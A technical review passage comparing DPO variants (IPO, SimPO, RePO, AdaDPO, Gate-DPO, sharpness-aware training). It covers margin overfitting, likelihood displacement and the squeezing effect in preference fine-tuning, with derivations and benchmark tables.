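Azar and colleagues tested the argument on bandit problems, in which a policy chooses among a few fixed responses with no prompt. The simplest problem has two responses, a uniform reference, and raters who always prefer y₁. If a response compared with itself counts as half a win, y₁ beats a random response 3/4 of the time and y₂ does so 1/4 of the time. The difference is 1/2, so IPO's optimal policy chooses y₁ with probability σ(0.5/τ), which is 0.99 at τ = 0.1, 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.51 at τ = 10. DPO's optimal policy chooses y₁ with probability 1 at every τ.

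In the next experiments they trained a policy over three responses for 18,000 steps with the Adam optimiser, and repeated each run with 10 random seeds. In one dataset, which compared each pair once, a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. DPO put all its probability on a at every value of τ. IPO's policy stayed close to uniform when τ was large. At τ = 1, minimising IPO's loss by hand gives probabilities of 0.45 for a, 0.32 for b and 0.23 for c.

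Azar and colleagues also tested a case in which one of three responses never wins. They report that DPO pushed that response's probability to zero at every τ, while IPO lowered it by an amount that depended on τ. They expect such responses to be common in practice, because many responses appear only once or twice in a small dataset. However, the dataset printed in the paper contains only the other two responses, each of which beats the other once. Neither loss has any gradient for the third response on that data, so the reported result presumably comes from a dataset in which the third response lost a comparison.

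The last experiment used four responses, three of which form a cycle. y₁ beats y₂ 99% of the time, y₂ beats y₃ 75%, and y₃ beats y₁ 75%. y₄ beats each of the others 75% of the time. At τ = 0.1, IPO reportedly settled on y₄ and DPO on y₁, because of the single 99% win rate. The printed win rates do not support the DPO result. The average log-odds are 0.82 for y₄ and 0.60 for y₁, so the log-odds objective favours y₄. The Bradley-Terry model that minimises DPO's loss also favours y₄, because it ranks responses by total wins when all pairs are equally common. None of the win rates is 0 or 1, so DPO's exact optimum should also move back towards the reference as τ grows, yet the paper reports that it did not.

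The worry about near-certain preferences still has some merit. If y₁ beat y₂ 99.9% of the time rather than 99%, the log-odds objective would favour y₁ instead of y₄. But DPO's loss has the same optimum as that objective only when the Bradley-Terry model holds. It doesn't hold in this example, and DPO's optimum would still favour y₄.

The two-response and three-response results follow from the mathematics, but they don't show how much the problem matters for language models, which have millions of shared parameters and usually train for only one or a few passes over the data. Azar and colleagues left experiments on language models to later work.

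### A target for the gap only

IPO's target keeps the margin finite, but it does not keep the policy close to the reference on responses that the data leave out. Every language dataset leaves out most of the responses that the reference can produce. In an example from the appendix of Azar and colleagues' paper, the reference is uniform over three responses, and the data compare only the first two. If y₁ always wins and τ = 1, every policy that makes y₁ about 1.65 times as likely as y₂ minimises the loss. The probabilities (0.62, 0.38, 0) and (0.0062, 0.0038, 0.99) both meet this condition.

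*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* concludes from this that the KL penalty fails in IPO as well as in DPO. It proposes a loss with two main parts. The first maximises π(y_w|x)/(π(y_w|x) + π(y_l|x)), which cannot exceed 1. The second replaces the KL penalty with a supervised term on the data that trained the reference model, which works much like the supervised term in the original SLiC-HF loss.

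### Pairs that stay in the wrong order

IPO sets its target relative to the reference model, so a policy can reach the target and still favour the rejected response. At τ = 0.1, the target is to raise the chosen response's log-probability by 5 relative to the rejected one's. If the reference gives the rejected response a log-probability 10 higher than the chosen one, a policy with zero IPO loss still gives it a log-probability 5 higher, which makes it about 148 times as likely. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever the reference favours the rejected response by more than 1/(2τ) in log-probability, a policy with zero IPO loss also favours it.

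A smaller τ would fix such pairs, but it would also raise the target margin for all the others. Correcting a pair whose preferred response starts 50 behind takes a τ below 0.01, which sets a target above 50 for every pair. Chen and colleagues suggest setting each pair's target separately, according to how far the reference model puts the preferred response behind.

They reached this point by studying ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. They measured it for a range of open models on six preference datasets, and most of the preference-tuned models scored below 60%. On AlpacaFarm, the dataset with four votes per pair, the model Zephyr scored 41.5% before DPO and 42.1% after. Scores below 50% partly reflect length, because chosen responses tend to be longer. Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens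 raised Zephyr's scores to 54.5% before DPO and 54.3% after.

Chen and colleagues then calculated how well a perfectly optimised model would rank the AlpacaFarm pairs, given the actual votes. They tried values of β from 0.01 to 10, and the median result for Zephyr was 99%, or 98% with length correction. The four tuned models they checked had real accuracies 19 to 59 percentage points below the median ideal accuracy.

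The exact training data for some of these models isn't public, so Chen and colleagues also ran DPO themselves, on models of three sizes with three seeds each. In a 2.8-billion-parameter model, most of the improvement came from widening margins on pairs that were already in the right order. DPO eventually corrected many more of the wrong pairs, but only long after the held-out loss had started to rise. In most runs of the two smaller models, that rise began after the first of five passes through the data.

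These results support only part of the case against DPO. The rising held-out loss is overfitting in the ordinary sense, and it fits the prediction that DPO keeps widening margins when it should stop. But at the point where a developer would normally stop training, DPO is still far from the extreme policies of the bandit experiments. The ideal accuracy is close to 100% because near-unanimous votes let DPO multiply the reference's ratio by enormous factors. The unlimited optimum that worries Azar and colleagues would therefore also correct the badly ranked pairs, and IPO's target rules it out.

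However, correcting more pairs does not necessarily produce better text. Chen and colleagues tested a version of DPO that multiplies the reference model's part of the loss by a factor between 0 and 2. A smaller factor makes wrong pairs easier to correct. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved together only when the factor was 1.25 or more. Chen and colleagues suspect that widening margins too far from the reference damages the general writing ability the model acquired in pretraining. They experimented only on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset.

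### A separate margin for each pair

IPO also sets the same target, a scaled margin of 1/2, for clear and doubtful preferences. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, points out that this margin is too large for subtle pairs and too small for obvious ones. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a margin of 1/2 corresponds to a 62% preference. A pair with a true preference of 55% should have a margin of 0.2, and one with a preference of 95% should have a margin of 2.9.

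This criticism relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which IPO doesn't use. But a uniform margin also departs from IPO's own theory. In the three-response experiment, a's margin over c should be twice its margin over b. Minimizing IPO's loss gives this solution because each response appears in two comparisons, and the targets average out. In a typical language dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so much less averaging occurs. Shared parameters may restore some of this averaging, since the model treats similar responses alike.

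Rho's method, MADPO, trains a reward model to estimate how clear each preference is, then uses the estimate to weight each pair's DPO loss. A coefficient above 1 strengthens subtle preferences, and a coefficient below 1 weakens obvious ones. For example, an estimated reward gap of 0.5 corresponds to a 62% preference. With a coefficient of 4, the pair's weight is 1.4 if the label agrees with the reward model and 0.3 if it disagrees, so on average the pair counts like an 88% preference.

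The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and about 98,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. Gemini 3 Flash judged summaries of 1,000 held-out posts, seeing each pair in both orders. MADPO's net win rate, its share of wins minus its share of losses, was 65 to 68 points against IPO, 31 to 35 against DPO, and 2 to 11 against β-DPO, which adjusts β for each batch.

Testing the two halves of the method separately is more revealing. The table gives net win rates against the model before preference training, over a range of sampling temperatures.

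| Method | Net win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | 42 to 45 |
| Weakening obvious preferences only | 48 to 52 |
| Strengthening subtle preferences only | 80 to 83 |

Weakening clear preferences helped a little, but strengthening subtle ones helped far more. If overfitting to clear preferences were DPO's main problem, weakening them should have helped most. The full method scored 5 points higher than the version that only strengthens subtle preferences when the model always chose its most likely next token, and the two were about level otherwise.

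MADPO also does not give the loss a floor. If a pair has one recorded label, multiplying its loss by a positive weight still leaves no finite margin that minimizes it. Rho's formula for the optimal margin relies on averaging over many possible labels. MADPO's gains are therefore evidence for treating pairs differently, not for capping the margin. They come from one model family and one task, as Rho acknowledges, and MADPO had more settings to tune than DPO or IPO.

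Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, set a margin for each pair without a reward model. They describe DPO as both overfitting and underfitting, since it makes large updates on pairs that are already in the right order and can make only small updates on pairs that are not. Their method builds on SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model. SimPO scores each response by its average log-probability per token, multiplied by β, and sets a fixed target for the chosen response's lead over the rejected one. AMaPO replaces the fixed target with one that depends on the current batch. Pairs whose lead is below the batch average get an extra margin that grows with the shortfall, while pairs above the average get none.

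On RM-Bench, a test of whether models can tell better responses from worse ones, a Llama 3 base model trained with AMaPO had an average accuracy of 58.6%, compared with 54.6% with DPO and 56.9% with SimPO. The difference was largest on hard pairs, where the better response has the worse style. DPO got 15.0% of these right, SimPO 23.3% and AMaPO 25.4%, so most of the improvement over DPO came from the features that AMaPO shares with SimPO.

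The evidence for the adaptive margin is mixed. The method is supposed to prevent overfitting by giving no extra margin to pairs that are already above average. Deng and colleagues removed parts of the method and measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in which a GPT-4 model compares answers with those of a baseline model. Removing this rule reduced the Llama 3 base model's win rate from 26.3% to 22.3%. On the instruction-tuned version, the same change raised the win rate from 46.1% to 48.6%, the best result of any variant, but lowered the score on a second benchmark, MT-Bench, from 7.2 to 6.7.

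### Back to the hinge

A hinge loss offers another way to stop a margin from growing. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, use the loss

L = max(0, γ − M)

where M is the chosen response's average log-probability per token minus the rejected response's. Once M passes the cut-off γ, the pair has no gradient. RePO has no reference model, no β and no supervised term, so γ is the only setting in the loss. It is also the limit of SimPO as β goes to infinity, when SimPO's smooth weighting turns into a switch.

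The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent. The first two columns are from Deng and colleagues and the last two from Wu and colleagues.

| Method | Llama 3 8B base | Llama 3 8B instruct | Llama 3 8B instruct | Gemma 2 9B instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 70.4 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 35.6 | 35.9 | 62.6 |
| SLiC | 12.3 | 26.9 | 26.9 | 65.1 |
| SimPO | 22.0 | 44.7 | 43.8 | 72.4 |
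| AMaPO | 26.4 | 46.1 | – | – |
| RePO | – | – | 46.7 | 73.6 |

IPO scored below DPO in all four columns, which is hard to explain if unlimited margins are DPO's main defect. The hinge alone does not explain RePO's lead either, because SLiC-HF also uses a hinge without a reference model and scored 20 points lower than RePO on Llama 3. Unlike SLiC-HF, RePO corrects for length and has no supervised term.

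Wu and colleagues also tested more directly whether DPO needs a floor, by keeping its margin and logistic loss but setting the gradient to zero once the margin passed a cut-off. On AlpacaEval 2, this raised DPO's win rate from 48.2% to 50.8% for a Llama 3 model trained on newer preference data, and from 70.4% to 71.8% for Gemma 2. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts with no correction for length, Llama 3 rose from 35.2% to 37.2% and Gemma 2 from 58.8% to 65.7%. These gains are mostly modest, and the cut-off may not account for all of them, because the modified loss also shifts the logistic curve, which increases the push on pairs below the cut-off. Still, they are the best evidence here that DPO wastes some of its training on pairs it has already separated.

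The position of the floor matters a great deal. Wu and colleagues tried six cut-offs between 0 and 1 with RePO's own loss, and win rates rose and then fell as the cut-off increased. A hinge can therefore over-optimise too, if its cut-off is too high. In a run with a cut-off of 0.4, 48% of the training pairs were past it at step 200 and 58% at step 400, near the end of training. The cut-off is per token, so for two responses of 200 tokens each, 0.4 is a total gap of 80. IPO's target at τ = 0.1 is 5, although IPO measures from the reference model and RePO measures from zero. Lowering the cut-off from 1.0 to 0.2 during training worked better than keeping it fixed. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that the model needs strong updates early, while it is underfitting, and a tighter limit later.

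## The view that pushing down rejected responses destabilises training

A floor limits how far the margin can grow, but training can still widen the margin by making both responses less likely, with the rejected one falling faster. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) reports this in Pythia-410M, a small open model trained with DPO on the Helpful and Harmless dialogues. The log-probability of rejected responses fell by 26.35 and that of chosen responses by 11.90, so the margin widened by 14.45. The log-probability of the model's own top choices rose by 5.85. For a 100-token response, a fall of 11.90 makes each token about 11% less likely on average, and the whole response about 150,000 times less likely.

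The size of this likelihood displacement varies widely. With the same method and dataset, the likelihood of chosen responses fell by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of GPT-4-rated answers from several models, it rose by 1.13 in LLaMA-7B. These runs lasted five or six passes through the data, longer than most DPO training, so the largest figures may overstate what happens in practice.

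One explanation is that training becomes unstable because of the half of the gradient that lowers the rejected response's log-probability. In the simplest model of DPO, however, this push never makes the chosen response less likely, which the explanation has to account for.

### Why a simple model predicts no displacement

Suppose a model picks from a fixed list of complete responses, and each response i has its own adjustable score v_i, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

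π_i = e^(v_i) / Σ_j e^(v_j)

The log-probability of the chosen response then has this derivative with respect to each logit:

∂log π(y_w)/∂v_i = 1 − π_i if i is the chosen response, and −π_i otherwise

The rejected response's derivative has the same form. DPO subtracts one from the other, so the −π_i terms cancel. A gradient step raises the chosen response's logit by some amount ε, lowers the rejected one's by ε, and leaves all other logits alone. Here ε is the learning rate times β·σ(−z). For a small step, the log-probabilities change by

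chosen: +ε·(1 − π(y_w) + π(y_l))

rejected: −ε·(1 + π(y_w) − π(y_l))

A probability can't exceed 1, so the first expression is never negative. Larger steps can't lower the chosen response's probability either, because a step multiplies the numerator of that probability by e^ε and the denominator by at most e^ε. The same argument applies to SLiC's hinge loss, and to IPO as long as the margin is below its target.

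If the chosen response has probability 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02, the chosen response's log-probability rises by 0.92ε, the rejected one's falls by 1.08ε, and every other response's falls by 0.08ε.

### What changes with shared parameters and token sequences

A language model uses the same parameters for all prompts and responses, rather than a separate logit for each response, so a training step on one pair also changes others. Yan and colleagues show that this sharing alone can cause displacement. They trained a small three-layer network to choose among ten responses to four prompts, with no tokens involved. The chosen responses became more likely early in training and less likely later, while the two responses that never appeared in the preference data gained probability.

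Splitting responses into tokens removes more of the protection. Suppose the chosen response is "It is safe" and the rejected one is "It was never safe". After "It", the words "is" and "was" compete in the same softmax, so the −π_i terms cancel exactly. The model then predicts "safe" after "It is" and "never" after "It was", with a separate softmax for each context. The downward push on "never" has no upward push in the same softmax to cancel the −π_i terms.

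*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the push against a rejected response also lowers the probability of the chosen one. To first order, this depends on the inner product of the two responses' log-probability gradients. If it is positive, a gradient step that lowers the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of the chosen one. In a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, it was positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs, which Yang and colleagues attribute mainly to the similarity of the paired responses. DPO also pushes the chosen response up, so in most pairs the two pushes work against each other. The chosen response didn't necessarily become less likely in all of those pairs, because the upward push can outweigh the downward one.

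### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, identified a more specific way the downward push does damage. When training only lowers the log-probability of one token, it reduces that token's logit by ε·(1 − π_l) and raises every other token's logit by ε times its own current probability. The most likely of these other tokens therefore gets the largest increase. Because probabilities must sum to one, less likely tokens can lose probability even though their logits went up.

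The table shows a small step against a token with probability 0.02.

| Token | Probability | Change in log-probability | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely token | 0.80 | +0.16ε | +0.131ε |
| Reasonable alternative | 0.10 | −0.54ε | −0.054ε |
| Another alternative | 0.08 | −0.56ε | −0.045ε |
| Rejected token | 0.02 | −1.62ε | −0.032ε |

Only a quarter of the top token's gain comes from the rejected token. The rest comes from alternatives that the step didn't target. If the rejected token's probability were practically zero and the top token's were 0.82, the step would still move about 0.108ε to the top token, all of it from the alternatives. But if all four tokens had a probability of 0.25, the other three would gain equally. The damage is therefore greatest when the model is already confident and the rejected token is unlikely.

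This is a problem for DPO on a fixed dataset, because the rejected responses often come from other models and may be unlikely under the model from the start, and training makes them even less likely. In his thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) argues that each rejected response has only a weak effect on any one chosen response, but that the effects of thousands of them add up. The upward push on a chosen response comes mostly from its own pair.

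Ren accepts that squeezing cancels out when both pushes act in the same context, as in the simple model above. To test whether squeezing returns with sequences, he simulated a model with 16 tokens that predicts each token from the one before, and trained it on random sequences of equal length. Its predictions became flatter with upward pushes only, but more peaked when he added equally strong downward pushes on other sequences.

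He also tracked the probabilities of several kinds of response in real language models, on 500 prompts from the training data. After ten passes of supervised training, he switched to DPO at the same learning rate. Log-probabilities then fell much faster than during supervised training, even for random strings of words not in the training data. To find where the probability went, he looked up the model's most likely next token at each position in the chosen response. The log-probability of these top tokens kept rising while that of chosen, rejected and unrelated responses fell. The log-probability of the top tokens also kept rising in random contexts.

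The rise in the top tokens' probability is the best evidence for squeezing, since a general loss of confidence would have lowered it too. It also counts against Yan and colleagues' claim that the lost probability disperses at random over unseen responses. Most unseen responses lose probability, while a few gain a great deal. In Mouiche and Bahi's run, unrelated responses fell by 27.55, more than the rejected ones did.

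Squeezing may also explain some of the repetitive text that DPO models produce after long training, because a model with very confident predictions can keep repeating a few common phrases. Ren found such text in his own models. Squeezing would also fit the strings of "when" that Rafailov and colleagues got when they applied a constant push to every pair.

Some papers use "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" as synonyms. Separating them is more useful, since researchers observe displacement and squeezing is one possible cause of it. Displacement is nearly absent in LLaMA-7B, so squeezing doesn't always outweigh the upward push.

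### Is the gradient unbalanced?

A different argument is that DPO trains harder on rejected responses than on chosen ones, because the loss has unequal derivatives with respect to their probabilities. Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaDPO*, give an example where the chosen response has a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02, which makes the chosen response's derivative a fifth of the rejected one's. Yan and colleagues consider what happens as the rejected response's probability approaches zero. Its derivative grows without bound while the chosen response's derivative vanishes, and they conclude that DPO degenerates into suppressing rejected responses.

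The imbalance does not survive the chain rule. Training adjusts parameters, and a probability's gradient with respect to the parameters is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm:

∇π = π·∇log π

Let w stand for β·σ(−z). The derivative of the loss is −w/0.10 for the chosen response and +w/0.02 for the rejected one. Multiplying each by its own probability leaves −w and +w:

chosen: −(w/0.10) · 0.10 · ∇log π(y_w) = −w·∇log π(y_w)

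rejected: (w/0.02) · 0.02 · ∇log π(y_l) = w·∇log π(y_l)

The fivefold difference disappears. In the simple model with independent logits, a step raises the chosen response's probability by 0.092ε and lowers the rejected one's by 0.022ε, so the chosen response's probability changes about four times as much. The AdaDPO paper itself notes that DPO is balanced in log-probabilities.

The claim that the rejected response's gradient explodes is wrong for the same reason. As π(y_l) approaches zero, the derivative with respect to π(y_l) grows like π(y_l)^(β−1), but multiplying it by π(y_l) gives π(y_l)^β, which shrinks to zero.

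However, DPO's weight on the pair, σ(−z), shrinks slowly. At β = 0.1, if the rejected response becomes ten billion times less likely while the chosen one stays as likely as before, the weight only drops from 0.5 to 0.09. DPO therefore keeps pushing down responses that the model would almost never produce, which is where squeezing does the most damage. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about models that process images and text. It argues that DPO's weighting doesn't reduce the push enough for rejected responses that are fairly easy to rule out.

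The real concern is how long training keeps pushing rejected responses down. Equalising the derivatives with respect to probability doesn't address this directly.

### Giving the rejected response less weight

DPO-Shift, Gradient-Gated DPO and AdaDPO all make the same basic change. They weight the rejected response's log-ratio less than the chosen one's. If f is the relative weight, the direction of the update becomes

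∇log π(y_w) − f·∇log π(y_l) = f·(∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l)) + (1 − f)·∇log π(y_w)

The right-hand side is an ordinary DPO step, scaled by f, plus supervised training on the chosen response, scaled by 1 − f. If f = 0.9, a tenth of the push on the chosen response comes from supervised training.

The smaller weight also makes the loss depend on the absolute level of the two log-ratios, whereas DPO's loss depends only on their difference. When both log-ratios shift by the same amount c, the quantity inside the sigmoid changes by β(1 − f)·c, so the loss falls when both responses become more likely. If f is above 1, the loss falls when both become less likely. Yang and colleagues tried f = 1.05 on Llama 3, and the model soon produced unreadable text.

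#### DPO-Shift

DPO-Shift uses one value of f for all pairs, either fixed or changing linearly during training. Yang and colleagues prove that a DPO-Shift step changes the chosen response's log-probability by the same amount as a DPO step plus an extra amount proportional to 1 − f. The extra amount is positive when the inner product of the two gradients is positive, as it was for most test pairs. The drawback is a smaller gain in separating the two responses. The term that governs this drawback had the unfavourable sign for 81.7% of the same pairs.

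Even a small change greatly affected absolute probabilities. With f = 0.95, the model's perplexity on held-out chosen responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, so that probability was about 22% with f = 0.95 and about 5% with DPO.

The effect on quality was much smaller. The table gives scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, with GPT-4o as the judge.

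| Weight on the rejected response | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 1 (DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |

At 0.95, the setting with the far better perplexity, neither model scored higher than it did with DPO, so restoring the chosen responses' probability doesn't guarantee better answers. The best weight also differed between the models, and scores rose and fell from one setting to the next, which suggests that part of the gain at 0.8 and 0.9 is noise. Yang and colleagues also had a language model compare the answers directly, and DPO-Shift usually won when f was close to 1. But the judge's instructions favoured answers closer to the dataset's reference answer, which gives an advantage to a method that imitates chosen responses more.

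#### Gradient-Gated DPO

Mouiche and Bahi reduce the weight only for rejected responses that are already unlikely. Their method, Gate-DPO, multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a gate

g = σ(50·(s − 0.10))

where s is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities under the current policy. The gate is 0.99 when s is 0.2, 0.5 when it is 0.1, and 0.08 when it is 0.05. Training treats g as a constant, so the model can't lower the loss by changing the gate. A second version replaces s with the tenth percentile of the token probabilities and uses a threshold of 0.005. This version is milder, since its gate never falls below 0.44.

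The gate also strengthens the push on the chosen response. Suppose β is 0.1, the chosen response's log-ratio is 1 and the rejected one's is −30. DPO's weight on the pair is σ(−3.1), or 0.04. A gate of 0.1 on the rejected term shrinks the scaled margin from 3.1 to 0.4, which raises the weight to 0.40 and makes the push on the chosen response about nine times as strong. The push on the rejected response is 0.1 times 0.40, or 0.04, almost the same as before. In a case like this, Gate-DPO works by strengthening the push on the chosen response, although its name suggests that it mainly weakens the push on the rejected one.

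The table shows changes in log-probability for Pythia-410M on the Helpful and Harmless data.

| Method | Margin | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Gate-DPO, whole response | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, least likely tokens | +8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

Gate-DPO's margin is about 40% smaller than DPO's, but the chosen responses become slightly more likely. IPO has the same margin as the first gated version and removes most of the fall in chosen responses, even though it doesn't reduce the rejected response's relative weight. Much of DPO's displacement in this run is therefore associated with its larger margin, as we would expect from the argument for a floor. Compared with IPO at the same margin, the gated version leaves chosen responses about 2 log units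 more likely and unrelated ones about 6 log units more likely.

With the same thresholds, chosen responses also became more likely in all eight combinations of model and dataset that Mouiche and Bahi tried. The evidence on answer quality is limited. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 picked the gated models' answers in 52.0% to 68.7% of comparisons, but these used only 30 prompts, and the study included no standard benchmarks or human ratings.

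Zhang and colleagues had already published almost the same loss for image-and-text models. Their gate uses the average log-probability per token instead of the geometric mean probability. They also begin with a round of supervised training that discourages overconfidence. With a 72-billion-parameter model, their method beat DPO on every captioning and question-answering benchmark they reported. For example, it scored 74.6% on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, compared with 71.1% for DPO.

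#### AdaDPO

AdaDPO keeps the rejected response's coefficient at β and raises the coefficient of the chosen response. To make the derivatives with respect to the two probabilities equal, it would have to multiply the chosen response's β by π(y_w)/π(y_l), or by the same ratio measured relative to the reference model. These ratios are enormous for long responses, so the practical version averages the log-ratios over tokens before comparing them and caps the multiplier at 2. For two responses of 100 tokens and a margin of 20, the multiplier is e^0.2, or 1.22, which gives the rejected response 0.82 times the weight of the chosen one.

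Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback with both AdaDPO and DPO, using 16 combinations of learning rate and β. AdaDPO's best length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 48.3%, against 46.4% for DPO. AdaDPO had the higher length-corrected win rate in 13 of the 16 combinations, but the higher uncorrected rate in only 9. Its best Arena-Hard score was slightly lower than DPO's (41.5% against 42.9%), and the two methods were level on MT-Bench.

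These results support AdaDPO as a modest improvement on one benchmark, but they don't support the theory behind it. At β = 0.01, raising the cap from 2 to 10 reduced the length-corrected win rate from 44.2% to 34.9%. If unequal derivatives were the problem, the looser cap should have helped, because it allows a more complete correction. Chen and colleagues treat displacement as a separate problem and leave to later work whether AdaDPO reduces it.

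### Changing how the optimiser takes its steps

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) keeps DPO's loss and changes the optimiser. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for parameters where the loss is low and stays low when the parameters change slightly. At each step it moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. The usual version nearly doubles training time. Luo and colleagues move only the output layer's parameters, which adds 2% to 3% to training time.

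Their reason for expecting this to help comes from a model with fixed features and a trainable output layer, the same setting that Ren and Sutherland used. They follow the difference between the predicted probabilities and the target, and split it into components along directions of different curvature. In one step, the component e_k along a direction with curvature λ_k becomes approximately

(1 − η·(λ_k + ρ·λ_k²))·e_k

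where η is the step size and ρ is the distance that SAM moves, both rescaled. A push against a response corresponds to a negative η, so the difference grows, and it grows fastest where curvature is high. With η = −0.1 and no SAM, a component grows by 5% per step if its curvature is 0.5 and by 1% if its curvature is 0.1. With ρ = −0.5, the growth falls to 3.75% and 0.95%. SAM thus slows the fastest-growing components most. In this formula ρ must have the same sign as η. In ordinary DPO code the minus sign is already in the loss, so developers use a positive ρ.

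Luo and colleagues tested the prediction on GPT-2 and on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. With SAM, chosen responses became more likely and the most confident responses stopped gaining probability, but the probability of rejected responses fell more slowly.

On the Helpful and Harmless dialogues, the DPO model's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses rose from 56.4% to 60.5%, and the same change raised SLiC-HF's from 54.7% to 62.2%. For Mistral 7B trained with DPO, the Arena-Hard score rose from 19.0% to 23.1%, but the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose only from 13.1% to 13.9%. In a safety test with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, DPO lowered the refusal rate on held-out harmful requests from 72.3% to 70.8%, while DPO with SAM raised it to 75.4%.

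The gains depend on ρ. On TL;DR, DPO's win rate against the supervised model was 84.2% without SAM, 89.6% at ρ = 10^−4 and 81.6% at ρ = 10^−2. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from less squeezing, because SAM often helps in ordinary supervised training, which has no rejected responses to push down, and here it also lowered the loss on held-out pairs.

### Why training still needs the push

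Training only on chosen responses would avoid any harm from pushing down rejected ones, but Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that it generally works worse. They compared supervised, contrastive and reinforcement learning methods on small constructed problems and full language models. Methods that push down some responses, or train on the model's own samples, generally beat methods that only raise the likelihood of responses in a fixed dataset. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to speed, because a downward push can move probability quickly from one group of responses to another, while imitation does so slowly.

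The four-token example above shows another weakness of imitation. If the chosen token is the alternative with probability 0.10, a supervised step on it raises its log-probability by 1.46ε but also raises the rejected token's by 0.54ε. The added probability comes mainly from the top token, and every unlikely token gains some, including the rejected one. Ren saw a similar effect in language models, where related but worse responses also became more likely early in supervised training on chosen responses.

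The DPO-Shift results agree with those of Tajwar and colleagues. Halving the push on rejected responses lowered Llama 3's MT-Bench score by about 0.4 points and Qwen 2's by about 0.7. Both still scored higher than the supervised models they started from.

Zhang and colleagues' captioning results are a partial exception. Supervised training beat DPO on several measures, including NoCaps, a test with unfamiliar objects, where it scored 120.4 to DPO's 118.9. DPO did better on Flickr30k. These benchmarks score captions by their overlap with human-written ones, so they directly reward imitation. They are weaker evidence about open-ended conversation, where many different answers can be good.

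Another option is to keep pushing down rejected responses, but only ones to which the model assigns high probability, where squeezing is weak. Ren uses this to explain why DPO tends to work better on pairs sampled from the current policy. But new samples need new labels, which usually means bringing back a reward model or another judge. To avoid this extra labelling when the dataset is fixed, Ren proposes including both the chosen and the rejected responses in the supervised training before DPO.

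As expected, this made the model slightly worse at first. Before DPO, its answers won about 47% of comparisons against a model trained only on chosen responses. After four passes of DPO, they won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. After six passes, they won 67% and 54%. Ren warns that the method is risky when rejected responses contain harmful material, because the model first learns to produce it.

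Mouiche and Bahi tried the same approach on Pythia-410M and found no reduction in displacement. The log-probability of chosen responses fell by 12.20 during DPO with the extra supervised training and by 11.90 without it. Both results can be right, because Ren compared the quality of the answers and Mouiche and Bahi measured log-probabilities. If both hold, Ren's better answers can't have come from preventing chosen responses from becoming less likely.

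## The view that the response pairs are at fault

The same loss function can make chosen responses more likely on one set of pairs and less likely on another. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, attribute this to how similarly the model represents the two responses in a pair. They call a drop in the chosen response's probability "displacement", which is benign if the lost probability goes to responses about as good, such as a rewording, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones, such as responses with the opposite meaning.

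Similar pairs are common in preference data. In UltraFeedback, Yang and colleagues found one pair in which both responses were "Female." and another in which the responses differed by little more than the words "the protagonist". Identical responses do no harm because their gradients cancel, but nearly identical ones leave a gradient that may have little to do with what makes either response good.

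### One prompt and one-word answers

Earlier work attributed displacement to long responses, large datasets or models with too little capacity. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers. Each prompt was a question about whether the model would say a given statement. After brief supervised training, they ran DPO for 100 steps with a β of 0.1. They repeated this ten times per word pair with different prompts, and discarded any run where the loss rose at any step.

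| Model | Trained to prefer | Fall in the chosen word's probability | Other words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", variants of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", variants of "no" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
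| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", variants of "sure" |

The drops in probability range from 0.21 to 0.96. When the two words differed clearly in meaning, the lost probability went to harmless variants, such as the same word in lower case or with a space in front. When they were close in meaning, some of it went to words with the opposite meaning.

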